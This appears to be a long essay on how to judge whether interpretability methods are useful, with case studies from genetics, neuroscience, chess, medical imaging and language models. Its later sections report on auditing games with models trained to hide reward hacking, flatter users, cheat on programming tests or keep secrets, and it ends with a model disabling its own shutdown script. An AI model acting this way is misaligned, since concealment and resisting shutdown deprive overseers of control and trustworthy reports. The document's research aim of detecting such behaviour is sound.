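A researcher exploring the inside of a network may not be able to fill in the problem statement. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) acknowledges that people who give explanations usually cannot list the decisions their listeners will face, and that much scientific explanation is like this. If there are a few plausible decisions, it suggests scoring the explanation for each one, weighting each score by how likely the listener is to face that decision, and adding up the results. For example, an explanation of the fraud model might help reviewers decide whether to block payments and developers decide whether to retrain the model. If the decisions can't be listed, it suggests using a general stand-in task, on the assumption that someone who asks why something happened needs information about its causes.

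Nanda and colleagues advise setting a time limit for exploratory work and checking it on a proxy task. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that success on a proxy task is informative only if it depends on something that also matters outside that task. For example, an explanation method might help reviewers detect fraud in last year's payments because all the fraudsters used new accounts, but it could fail as soon as the fraudsters changed tactics. A researcher who uses a proxy task should therefore write down which real decision it represents and why success should carry over to that decision.

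Exploratory studies can also supply the missing parts of a problem statement. Hullman and colleagues suggest using them to learn how people in a particular setting value different outcomes, and giving those values to the participants in a later experiment. At the bank, a researcher might interview reviewers and discover that a wrongly blocked payment costs far more than 20 when the customer is a small business waiting to pay its staff.

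The objection is a good reason not to require a problem statement at the start of every project. It is much weaker once an author claims that a method is useful, because the author must then have a user in mind and can write the statement before testing the claim.

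## Using the method to answer a scientific question

In science, an interpretation should often help researchers decide which experiment to run next. A laboratory can test only a few of the possible combinations of genes, so a method that ranks them well could save years of work. Iterative random forests provide such a ranking, and Murdoch and colleagues used them as their example of indisputable relevancy. Researchers first compared the method's output with known biology, and later used a newer method based on it to choose genes for an experiment on heart muscle cells.

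### How iterative random forests find interactions

An interaction is a combination of features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. For example, a gene might switch on only when two proteins are both attached to nearby DNA. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, because 1,000 features form about 166 million sets of three.

A decision tree sorts examples with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a protein's level is above a threshold. A random forest combines the predictions of hundreds of trees, each grown on a random resample of the data. When choosing each question, the algorithm considers only a small random subset of the features. Forests often predict well, but nobody can understand hundreds of trees by reading them.

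Basu, Kumbier and colleagues (2017), in *iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions*, begin by growing several forests in a row. In the first, every feature is equally likely to be selected. The algorithm then measures how much each feature helped separate the two classes and uses these scores as the odds of selection in the next forest. After a few rounds, useful features tend to appear near the top of the trees. A feature that is useless by itself then has a better chance of appearing below the feature it depends on.

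The next step is to find features that recur together. Each example follows one path down each tree, and the questions on that path use a set of features. The algorithm takes the sets for several random examples from one class and keeps only the features they share. With five examples, a combination found on 80% of the paths survives about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), while a combination found on 20% of the paths survives about once in 3,000. Repeating this hundreds of times finds the common combinations without listing all the possible ones.

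Some of these combinations may be accidents of the data. The algorithm therefore repeats the final forest and the search on *B* bootstrap samples, which are random resamples of the original data. The stability score of a combination *S* is the share of samples in which the search finds it:

sta(S) = (number of bootstrap samples in which the search finds S) / B.

A pair that appears in 14 of 20 samples scores 0.7. Basu and colleagues used 10 to 30 samples and treated pairs scoring above 0.5 as stable.

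They tested the procedure on artificial data in which they had planted rules, sometimes swapping up to 30% of the labels to add noise. In many settings, the most stable interaction was the complete planted rule, for rules of up to eight features. An ordinary forest searched in the same way rarely recovered more than two features together, although it predicted about equally well. This is good evidence of descriptive accuracy, but it can't show whether real biology contains such rules.

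### Sixteen known pairs out of twenty

Basu and colleagues then tried to predict which stretches of DNA in fruit-fly embryos act as enhancers, meaning that they help switch genes on. Their data covered 7,809 stretches, with measurements of 23 transcription factors (proteins that attach to DNA and regulate genes) and 13 chemical modifications of the proteins that package DNA. They trained the forest on about half of the stretches and tested it on the rest.

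The method found 20 stable pairs of transcription factors. Earlier research had reported 16 of them (80%) as physical interactions. Three of the known pairs linked the proteins Giant, Krüppel and Hunchback, whose interactions are among the best studied in the early embryo.

The result that Murdoch and colleagues describe as "80% accuracy" measures agreement with earlier findings. Measuring accuracy would require knowing whether the other four pairs are mistakes or real interactions that nobody had looked for. A perfect method would score below 100% if the literature were incomplete.

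The figure is also hard to judge without a base rate. Twenty-three proteins form 253 pairs. Suppose, hypothetically, that biologists had already reported 40 of those pairs. Then 20 pairs picked at random would include about three known ones, and 16 would be an impressive score. If they had reported 150, a random pick would include about 12. Researchers have studied these proteins heavily, so the base rate could be fairly high.

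The comparison also involves different kinds of interaction. Basu and colleagues warn that an interaction in the forest need not be physical. Two proteins may both be necessary for an enhancer to work without touching each other, and the measurements came from whole embryos, which mix many kinds of cell.

A method that missed Giant and Krüppel would have been hard to take seriously, and one that recovers known biology without having it as an input has probably learned something real. But this doesn't mean that a new candidate has an 80% chance of being right. The known pairs may have been discovered because they are strong and easy to detect, in which case the method would do worse on the rest.

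This matters most for the combinations of three, which were the main reason for developing the method. One combines Krüppel and Giant with a protein called Zelda. Where Krüppel levels were below the median, fewer than 10% of the stretches were active enhancers, whatever the levels of the other two proteins. Where Krüppel was above the median and the other two were also high, the share reached 60%. This suggests that an enhancer needs all three. Basu and colleagues say the results for pairs "give us hope" for the larger combinations, which they present as candidates for later experiments.

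### From 15 million variants to three interactions

In *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023) ran laboratory tests on candidate gene interactions found with a random forest. Cardiac hypertrophy is a thickening of the heart muscle that raises the risk of heart failure and sudden death. Epistasis is an interaction between genes. Most genetic studies can miss epistasis because they test one variant at a time and assume that the effects add up.

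The data came from 29,661 participants in UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million people in Britain. An existing neural network outlined the heart wall in each person's MRI scan, and the team used the outlines to calculate the mass of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, relative to body size.

The participants' genetic data contained about 15 million variants, far too many for the forest. The team ran two standard analyses that test one variant at a time, took the top 1,000 variants from each, and merged the lists, leaving 1,405. This makes the search feasible, but it probably excludes pairs of variants that have a large effect together and none separately.

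Heart mass was still very hard to predict from these variants, so the team dropped the people in the middle of the range and trained the forest to tell high heart mass from low. Because any cutoff is arbitrary, they tried the top and bottom 15%, 20% and 25%, and kept only results that held for all three. The importance of individual variants was also very unstable, because neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so they grouped the variants by nearby gene and scored the groups instead.

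The method picked out six regions of the genome and three interactions. All three interactions involved the region around CCDC141, a gene researchers have not yet studied extensively. That region interacted with the regions around IGF1R, which helps regulate heart development, and TTN, which has long been associated with heart muscle disease, and with the region near TNKS.

### A classifier that barely beats chance

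The forest's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the high and low groups, was about 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy this low might seem to rule out interpreting the model under Murdoch and colleagues' standard of predictive accuracy.

The signal is weak but probably real. With the 20% cutoff, about 2,000 of the 5,000 people in the validation set fall into the high or low group. Guessing on 2,000 people would give an accuracy within about two points of 50% in 95% of cases. The 55% may be slightly too high, because the team also used validation accuracy to decide how many variants to keep. Wang and colleagues did require a minimum accuracy before interpreting a model. They had first tried to predict diagnoses of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart, but no model passed 50%, so they abandoned that analysis without interpreting the forest.

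A true interaction can also leave most cases unpredictable. Suppose half of a group has high heart mass, and 20% of the group carries a particular pair of gene variants. Among the carriers, 60% have high mass, compared with 47.5% of everyone else. Someone who knew only who carried the pair would guess "high" for carriers and "low" for the rest, and would be right 54% of the time (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.525). Heart mass also depends on exercise, blood pressure, age and hundreds of other genes.

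Many forests could reach 55%, and they might rely on different genes. When a model predicts almost perfectly, an explanation of it has to account for nearly every case, which rules out most alternatives, but a model at 55% rules out very few. The stability checks help with accidents of sampling, but not with a bias that runs through the whole dataset, since every resample contains it.

TTN and CCDC141 illustrate this problem because they are neighbours on the genome. Variants in neighbouring genes are often inherited together, which can make one effect look like an interaction between two genes. Wang and colleagues reply that the correlation between any two of their selected variants was low, with r² below 0.6, but an r² of 0.6 is a correlation of 0.77, which is not especially low. Their better argument is that the selected TTN variants were less likely than other TTN variants to be close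 to CCDC141, the opposite of what one would expect if closeness had produced the result. This problem does not affect IGF1R, which is on a different chromosome.

Further analysis of the same data could not settle such doubts. Kay (2026), in *Behind the Science*, an article from Stanford's medical school, quotes Euan Ashley, whose laboratory worked on the study, as saying that to show causality the team had to "go into cells and actually manipulate those genes". The classifier's weakness does not affect the result of such an experiment. If silencing two genes has a joint effect that their separate effects don't predict, this is true however the researcher found the pair.

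### Silencing the genes

The team grew heart muscle cells from stem cells. Some came from a patient with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy and carried the mutation responsible, and others were healthy. Short pieces of RNA reduced the activity of one gene or of two at once, while control cells received scrambled RNA with no target. The researchers then pumped the cells through a narrow channel past a high-speed camera and measured them. Wang and colleagues give these changes in median size for the interaction that the forest had ranked highest:

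| Genes silenced | Cells with the mutation | Healthy cells |
|---|---|---|
| IGF1R only | −5.3% | −6.6% |
| CCDC141 only | −3.2% | No effect |
| Both | −8.5% | −9.3% |
| Sum of the separate effects | −8.5% | −6.6% |

The last row adds the separate effects of silencing each gene. In healthy cells, silencing CCDC141 had no effect by itself but added 2.7 points to the effect of silencing IGF1R, as expected if the two genes interact. In the cells with the mutation, the joint effect is exactly the sum of the separate effects, so these figures show no interaction. Wang and colleagues nevertheless report strong statistical evidence against additivity in both types of cell (p < 0.0001).

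The two results can both be correct. The statistical test used individual cells and adjusted for differences between batches, which the medians in the table do not show. Silencing both genes also shrank large cells more than small ones, so the interaction may be stronger in the enlarged cells that matter most in the disease. Still, the headline figures show the interaction only in the healthy cells.

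Results for the other pair were more mixed. Silencing CCDC141 and TTN together reduced cell size by 5.8% in healthy cells and by 3.3% in cells with the mutation, barely more than the 3.2% from silencing CCDC141 alone. Wang and colleagues again found non-additive effects in both types of cell, but in a later analysis they found that these effects ran in opposite directions.

*Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy*, the version of the study published in *Nature Cardiovascular Research* in June 2025, still concludes that interactions between the three genes change cell growth non-additively. It also draws on tissue from 313 human hearts. The activity of the genes was strongly correlated in healthy hearts and more weakly correlated in failing ones. This fits the hypothesis, though heart failure changes the activity of many genes at once.

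The experiment tested the forest's finding indirectly. The forest identified common variants near certain genes, whereas the experiment reduced the activity of the genes themselves. The experiment also measured single cells in a channel, not the mass of a beating heart. The participants were all White British, and the team could not repeat the genetic analysis elsewhere because no other large study combined heart MRI with genetic data.

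*Discovery and characterization of gene-by-environment and epistatic genetic effects*, a separate study of medaka, a small fish, found an interaction involving the fish version of CCDC141 that depended on the environment. The trait was heart rate, so the study gives a little support to the idea that CCDC141 interacts with other genes, but not to the particular pairs identified using the forest.

Publicity can easily omit such distinctions. Kay writes that silencing any pair of the genes TTN, CCDC141 and IGF1R reduced cell enlargement, but the team silenced only two of the three possible pairs. The article also says that mutations in only one gene leave cells relatively unaffected, but in the experiment, silencing IGF1R alone produced well over half of the joint effect.

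### Images for single neurons

Neuroscientists have used interpretation to work out what a single brain cell responds to. They do not fully understand the role of V4, a region of the visual cortex. In *The DeepTune framework for modeling and characterizing neurons in visual cortex area V4*, Abbasi-Asl, Chen and colleagues (2018) used existing recordings of 71 V4 neurons responding to thousands of natural photographs. For each neuron, they built 18 models based on neural networks that accurately predicted its response to an image.

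The interpretation is an image. An algorithm adjusts the image's pixels to raise the response that a model predicts, until the image shows what should excite the neuron most, such as a curved edge or a certain texture. One model might produce odd details that reflect its own construction more than the neuron, so the researchers combined the 18 models to produce a consensus image, which keeps what the models have in common.

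Basu and colleagues checked stability by applying the same method to bootstrap samples of the data. This check instead varies the method across 18 models trained on the same data. Neither check catches every error. For example, all 18 models could share the same mistake because they learned from the same recordings.

The images agreed with earlier findings that V4 neurons respond to a variety of shapes and textures. They also suggested that nearly half of the neurons have strong suppressive tuning (certain patterns reduce their activity), a less familiar finding. The natural next experiment is to record from a neuron while showing the animal that neuron's consensus image. If the neuron responds no more strongly to this image than to an ordinary photograph, the image reflects the models more than the brain.

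### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

The chess study that Bau and Orgad and colleagues both admire also included a new test, this time on people. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, so it may have learned things that no human player knows. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such knowledge in the network's internal activity. They represented a concept as a direction in that activity and illustrated it with chess positions where the concept matters.

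Most directions in a network are useless, so the researchers filtered them twice. They kept a concept only if another AI player could learn it from the example positions and it contained information missing from human games. These filters reject bad candidates without using a grandmaster's time.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones.

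All four players could have improved by chance, but other explanations are more likely. If each player had a fixed 40% chance of solving any puzzle, and faced 12 before the lesson and 12 after, a given player would improve by luck about 42% of the time, and all four would improve only about 3% of the time. The second set of puzzles might have been easier, or the players might have grown used to the kind of move that AlphaZero prefers. The study had no comparison group to rule out either possibility. A useful comparison group would study AlphaZero's solutions to positions picked without regard to any concept. If those players improved as much, the improvement could be attributed to seeing AlphaZero's play and not to the method that extracted the concepts.

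Grandmasters are as qualified as anyone to judge a new idea in chess, which makes them unusually good participants for this study. The researchers called the study preliminary. It measured whether the grandmasters' moves agreed with AlphaZero's, a sensible standard given how well AlphaZero plays, but it did not test whether the grandmasters went on to win more games.

### Is the relevancy indisputable?

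Murdoch and colleagues had a stake in their examples, because Kumbier and Yu also worked on iterative random forests, and Abbasi-Asl and Yu on DeepTune. That doesn't make the examples bad, but "indisputable" is a strong word to use about one's own methods.

The heart study has the strongest claim to having answered a scientific question this way, because the experiment came after the interpretation and could have contradicted it. It shows that the forest led the team to at least one pair of genes worth studying. It is less clear whether the team needed the forest. Earlier research had already linked both CCDC141 and TTN to heart mass, and some geneticists had assumed that CCDC141 acted through TTN, so a biologist could have thought of testing that pair without the forest.

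IGF1R is a better case for the method. None of its variants reached statistical significance when analysed one at a time, so a researcher using the usual threshold would have overlooked it. A researcher using a looser threshold might have noticed it, since its variants ranked high enough to be among the 1,405. The team later ran several older methods on the same genetic data, including a regression on pairs of variants, and argued that these struggled with such a weak signal. But nobody tested the older methods' top pairs in the laboratory, so the comparison lacks the study's most important kind of evidence.

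It is also hard to say how often the method fails, because the team tested only two of the forest's three candidate interactions in cells. They silenced the genes for those two and reported both as successes. The one they did not test in the cells was the interaction with the region near TNKS.

Even if every pair the forest chose passed the test, the result would mean little without knowing how common such interactions are. Silencing a gene that matters to heart muscle will often change the size of the cells, and with tens of thousands of cells a statistical test can detect very small departures from additivity. Two random pairs would both pass 25% of the time if half of all pairs of heart genes would pass, but only 1% of the time if one in ten would. The team could have estimated the share of pairs that pass by silencing some that the forest had not chosen.

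A successful experiment is stronger evidence about the genes than about the method that selected them. The interaction between CCDC141 and IGF1R would be just as real if the two genes had been chosen at random, so confirming it does not by itself show that the forest selects genes better than random choice would.

### From a list of candidates to a fair test

A researcher who wants credit for the method as well as the discovery has to plan for both. Suppose a laboratory can silence at most 24 pairs of genes.

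1. **Check stability.** The researcher confirms that the model predicts better than chance on new data, and then repeats the analysis with different resamples, cutoffs and reasonable kinds of model. Only the candidates that keep appearing go forward. It is best to fix the threshold beforehand, since a researcher who adjusts it afterwards can rescue a favourite.

2. **Compare with known results.** If the list contains few well-established interactions, something is probably wrong. If it contains many, the researcher should work out how many a random list would contain. Findings published after the data were collected make a stricter test, because they could not have influenced the choice of features.

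3. **Choose the candidates in advance.** The researcher writes down all 24 pairs before any cells are silenced. Twelve might be the forest's most stable new pairs, six the favourites of a simpler method, and six random pairs of genes that are active in heart muscle. Including the random pairs may feel like a waste of money, but without them nobody can interpret the other results.

4. **Run a new experiment and report every pair.** The people who measure the cells should not know which list a pair came from. Suppose eight of the forest's 12 pairs interact, compared with three of the simpler method's six and one of the six random ones. The forest looks better than random choice, though with so few pairs even this is uncertain. Its lead over the simpler method, 67% to 50%, could easily be luck.

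The same plan works outside genetics. A neuroscientist could record a neuron's responses to its consensus image, images from a simpler model, and ordinary photographs. A chess coach could mix lessons on extracted concepts with lessons on random positions.

Testing the other pairs as well as the most promising ones costs more, and a biologist who mainly wants to understand the heart may reasonably spend the whole budget on the promising ones. The biologist can still claim the discovery, but would have to test the other pairs to claim that the interpretation method was responsible for it.

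## Using the method to find and fix faults in a model

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) reported that AI systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on shortcuts instead of signs of the disease. The systems looked accurate but failed on X-rays from new hospitals. A shortcut, or spurious cue, is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it. For example, if most X-rays of infected patients come from one hospital and most of the others from a second, a classifier can do well just by recognising the hospital. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) mentions a similar model for detecting hip fractures, which relied on the type of scanner.

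Finding faults like these is a practical problem that interpretation methods could help solve. A developer needs to find the shortcut before a hospital uses the model, and a method is relevant if it helps the developer do this better than ordinary testing would. Researchers can also check the answer more easily than in biology, because they can plant a fault and know exactly what an investigator should find.

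### Planting a fault and looking for it

The researcher first needs a model with a known fault. In one experiment, Adebayo and colleagues pasted a hospital's initials onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and then trained a classifier to sort X-rays by age group. To check that a model has learned such a shortcut, they take images without the tag that the model puts in some other group, add the tag, and count how many move:

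spurious score = (images that move to the tagged group) / (images tested).

They treated a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85 and as clean if it scored below 0.1.

Investigators who don't know which models are faulty then examine them, some with the interpretation method and some without. The set should include models without faults, because otherwise an investigator who reports a fault every time would always be right.

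Suppose investigators examine ten faulty models and ten clean ones. With heatmaps, they catch eight of the faulty models and wrongly accuse five of the clean ones. With ordinary tests, they catch six and wrongly accuse one. Counting only the faulty models caught would favor the heatmaps but ignore their false alarms, which matter more when faults are rare. If only 50 of every 1,000 models in real use had this kind of fault, heatmaps would produce 40 correct alarms and 475 false ones at the same rates, so about one alarm in 13 would be right. For ordinary tests, it would be about one in four. A hospital might still prefer the heatmaps if missing a fault could do serious harm and checking an alarm takes little effort.

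The last step is to repair the fault and measure again. The developer might remove the tag from the training images, retrain the model, and find that the spurious score has fallen from 0.9 to 0.05. Accuracy on the original data may fall too, because the model can no longer use the shortcut. The retrained model may also have switched to another shortcut, such as the scanner, so the developer should test it on X-rays from a hospital that supplied none of the training data.

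### Cues that nobody suspects

Developers had some reason to expect that explanations would reveal shortcuts, since LIME had exposed a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, using three planted cues: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background.

For the tag, they measured how closely each heatmap resembled an ideal one that highlights only the tag. Identical heatmaps score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. The table gives the results for two kinds of heatmap on images that contain the tag.

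| Heatmap and task | Model relies on the tag | Model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Plain gradient, knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Plain gradient, dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Guided Backpropagation, hand X-rays | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Guided Backpropagation, knee X-rays | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Guided Backpropagation, dogs | 0.88 | 0.81 |

A highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model uses it, because the heatmaps highlighted the tag almost as much when the model didn't use it. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, the clean model's heatmaps matched the tag slightly better than the faulty model's did. The methods did worse on the blurred background, which they revealed poorly even when the researchers knew it was there.

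Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, lists of influential training images, or TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses, such as stripes. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only one group about possible spurious cues.

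People who were not warned gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 with none. People who were warned gave it a median of 2 with TCAV, 3 with the other explanations and 4 with none. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people who did not know what to look for. That is slightly harsh, because the explanations did make people more doubtful. But a rating of 3 would probably not stop anyone from using a faulty model, and the lists of training images lowered the clean model's rating by just as much.

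*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply from the same year, argued that some explanations may be effective after all. It proposed a measure that can compare explanations of any kind when the cue is unknown. This measure can show that an explanation contains useful information, but the human study is better evidence of whether people notice it.

The methods were best at confirming a suspicion. But a developer who already suspects that the tag affects the model's predictions can test this more simply by pasting it onto a few hundred images and counting how many predictions change.

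### Steering and detection in language models

Shortcuts in language models are harder to spot than a tag on an X-ray, and for several years researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would help find them. These networks split a model's internal activity into features labelled in words, so a developer could in principle look for a feature labelled "flattery" and turn it down.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested methods for detection and steering on 500 mostly harmless concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two small open models from Google's Gemma family. In the detection test, each method had to separate passages that contained a concept from passages that did not. The score is the chance that a random passage with the concept ranks above a random passage without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

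In the steering test, the model had to answer ordinary requests while working the concept into its reply. A language model graded each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the request, and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero, so a method can't score well by making the model just repeat the name of the bridge.

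| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT) | – | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

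Difference in means is among the simplest methods of this kind. It averages the model's internal activity *h* over passages with the concept and subtracts the average over passages without it, giving w = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻). To steer the model, it adds a multiple of *w* to *h*. Difference in means beat the sparse autoencoders on both tests, but asking the model in plain words worked best for steering.

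A classifier that only counts words, with no access to the model's internals, scored 0.914 for detection. Much of the detection test can therefore be solved from the text alone, so a score above 0.9 does not show that a method has revealed anything about the model. The steering results are more informative, but they don't cover every reason for wanting an alternative to prompting, such as the risk that a user might talk a model out of its instructions.

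Wu and colleagues took the concepts from the autoencoders' own labels, which should have given the autoencoders an advantage. But many of these labels were shallow, and they partly blame them for the poor scores. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, provide some support for this explanation. They used labelled data to choose and name the features, and came close to LoRA's performance on the same benchmark, a large improvement, though LoRA was itself well behind prompting. Needing labelled data also removes one of the main attractions of sparse autoencoders, that nobody has to say in advance what to look for.

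Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on a task closer to finding a fault, which was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Classifiers built on autoencoder features did worse than linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the model's internal activity and need little compute. Partly because of this result, the team reduced its basic research on sparse autoencoders.

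In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders at first seemed promising for identifying spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but that simple baselines achieved similar results. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers recall that this happened repeatedly. They would get a promising result, try hard to find a strong baseline, and then see the advantage vanish. They had wanted the autoencoders to outperform the baselines, and a less persistent team could have published the promising results in good faith.

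### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group of researchers plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it. In a well-known game from 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it, and to conceal this objective when questioned. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of investigators found the objective.

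The game showed that people can find a hidden objective, but four teams are too few to measure how often they would. Three of the four succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 99% for the success rate. People also can't play again once they know the answer, so researchers can't easily compare tools.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as needed. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess to it, which gave 56 models. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with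 each set of tools, for 896 runs per set.

With only an ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It used a second language model to write many fragments of text, had the suspect model continue them outside the usual chat format, and gave the agent the results. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest type of document-trained model, but lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points on the models with the stronger training against confession.

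Comparing a sparse autoencoder only with chatting could make it look more useful than it is. For example, some of the models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. In one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs by chatting and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. But it succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, and in 15 with either of two tools that only wrote prompts.

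A tool can also reveal the right evidence without helping the agent find the fault. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The autoencoder picked out features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Another tool, which altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, led models to confess to faults they did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

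A stronger agent might make better use of the same tools. The scoring also allows nine wrong guesses without penalty, and every model has a planted behaviour to find. The benchmark therefore measures how well an agent finds these behaviours far better than it measures false alarms, which matter in real audits. Adding ordinary models with no planted behaviour and penalising wrong guesses would help, but ordinary models have quirks of their own, so researchers would have to decide which count as faults.

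### Planted faults may be easier to find

The results of an auditing game depend heavily on how the researchers planted the fault. Averaged across all tools, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training not to confess. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned the same set of behaviours from example conversations and had the stronger training not to confess.

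*How to train your model organism* (2026) found a similar dependence in models with biases planted in clinical tasks. (A "model organism" is a language model with a deliberately planted fault.) The more readily a model put its bias into words, the more often an auditor found the bias by questioning the model (correlation 0.79). A high success rate in such a game may therefore reflect the models' readiness to state their biases as much as the auditor's skill.

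Planting can also favour tools that read a model's internals. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested models trained to keep secrets, including one that hides a particular word. In one case, training biased the model's internal activity towards the secret, which made the interpretability tools "unrealistically effective". The tools did less well when an auditor asked about the secret directly, because the model could refuse without using the secret internally, leaving them nothing to detect.

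Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) test the objection most directly in *Would this change your answer?*, by looking for odd behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI investigator pick out surprising replies and edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B wrongly described the output of a small function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies. The function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11 when given 10 and 2, but the model said 2 to 9. The names of the two inputs had misled the model: when the investigator renamed them *a* and *b*, the error appeared in only one of 30 replies.

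Karvonen and colleagues then turned these experiments into a prediction test. A second AI agent saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by 15 points or less. The agent worked either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle, or a network that describes internal activity in sentences.

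None of the tools improved the predictions. The result held for two target models and three families of predicting agent, and an overnight attempt to optimise the prompts and settings did not change it. The tools changed some of the agent's answers, but the harmful changes offset the helpful ones. All four researchers had worked on activation oracles, which gave them some incentive to find that the tools helped.

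They suggest a plausible reason for the difference from auditing games. A planted secret often shows up as an out-of-place idea, such as a particular word that is active inside a model when the conversation has not mentioned it. The cause of a natural error is usually already in the prompt. The tools would show that the model was representing the names *max* and *min* and the range of numbers, which a reader could have guessed, but they almost never connected the two. The network that writes sentences produced an explicit causal claim for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a behaviour.

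The test did not let the agent intervene on the model, which rules out some of the more powerful interpretability methods, and nobody knows how well a perfect predictor would have done. A full investigation of one behaviour cost about $1–2, and in practice a developer would not need a prediction, because running the edited prompt gives the answer. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, but argue that a failure where the answer is easy to check is a bad sign for cases where nobody can check it.

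The tools may still be better at suggesting explanations than at choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the network that writes sentences had suggested why a model misbehaved. In one, a model answered English prompts in Russian because its training data paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. In all four cases, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are very few, and a guess is easier to recognise as correct once you know the answer. But the comparison is sensible, and anyone who claims that a tool generates useful hypotheses could run it in an afternoon.

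### Proxy tasks and real audits

Finding planted faults is a kind of proxy task, and in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and colleagues propose judging methods by such tasks. They recommend that a project begin with a real goal, which they call a North Star, such as identifying hidden goals in future AI systems. The researcher then picks a proxy task that can be done with today's models, such as an auditing game. They consider a proxy task good if success on it would convince the researcher that they had made progress towards the real goal.

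Nanda and colleagues recognize that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only a model thinking "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss a model that lies more carefully. They also hold work on models with planted faults to a higher standard than work on real models, because planted faults may be artificial in ways that keep the results from carrying over. They don't want evidence stated purely in the field's own terms. Showing that a change to a model's internal activity makes it blackmail people more often is stronger evidence than reporting that a feature seems to represent the model's awareness of being tested.

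The programme allows for fixing faults as well as finding them. In one project that Nanda and colleagues supervised, every training example contained a spurious cue, and the task was to stop a model from learning the cue without changing the data. The eventual method removed the parts of the model's internal activity that corresponded to unwanted concepts. The restriction on changing the data is artificial, but developers sometimes can't remove a cue from their data. Because the restriction was stated beforehand, it also justifies leaving out the most obvious baseline, which is cleaning the data.

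Sometimes researchers can explain and fix a naturally occurring fault with a simpler method, without looking inside the model. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, even after a request to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it had been told to finish a set of maths problems and to accept being shut down, and it could not do both. To test this explanation, they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, and the model then complied every time.

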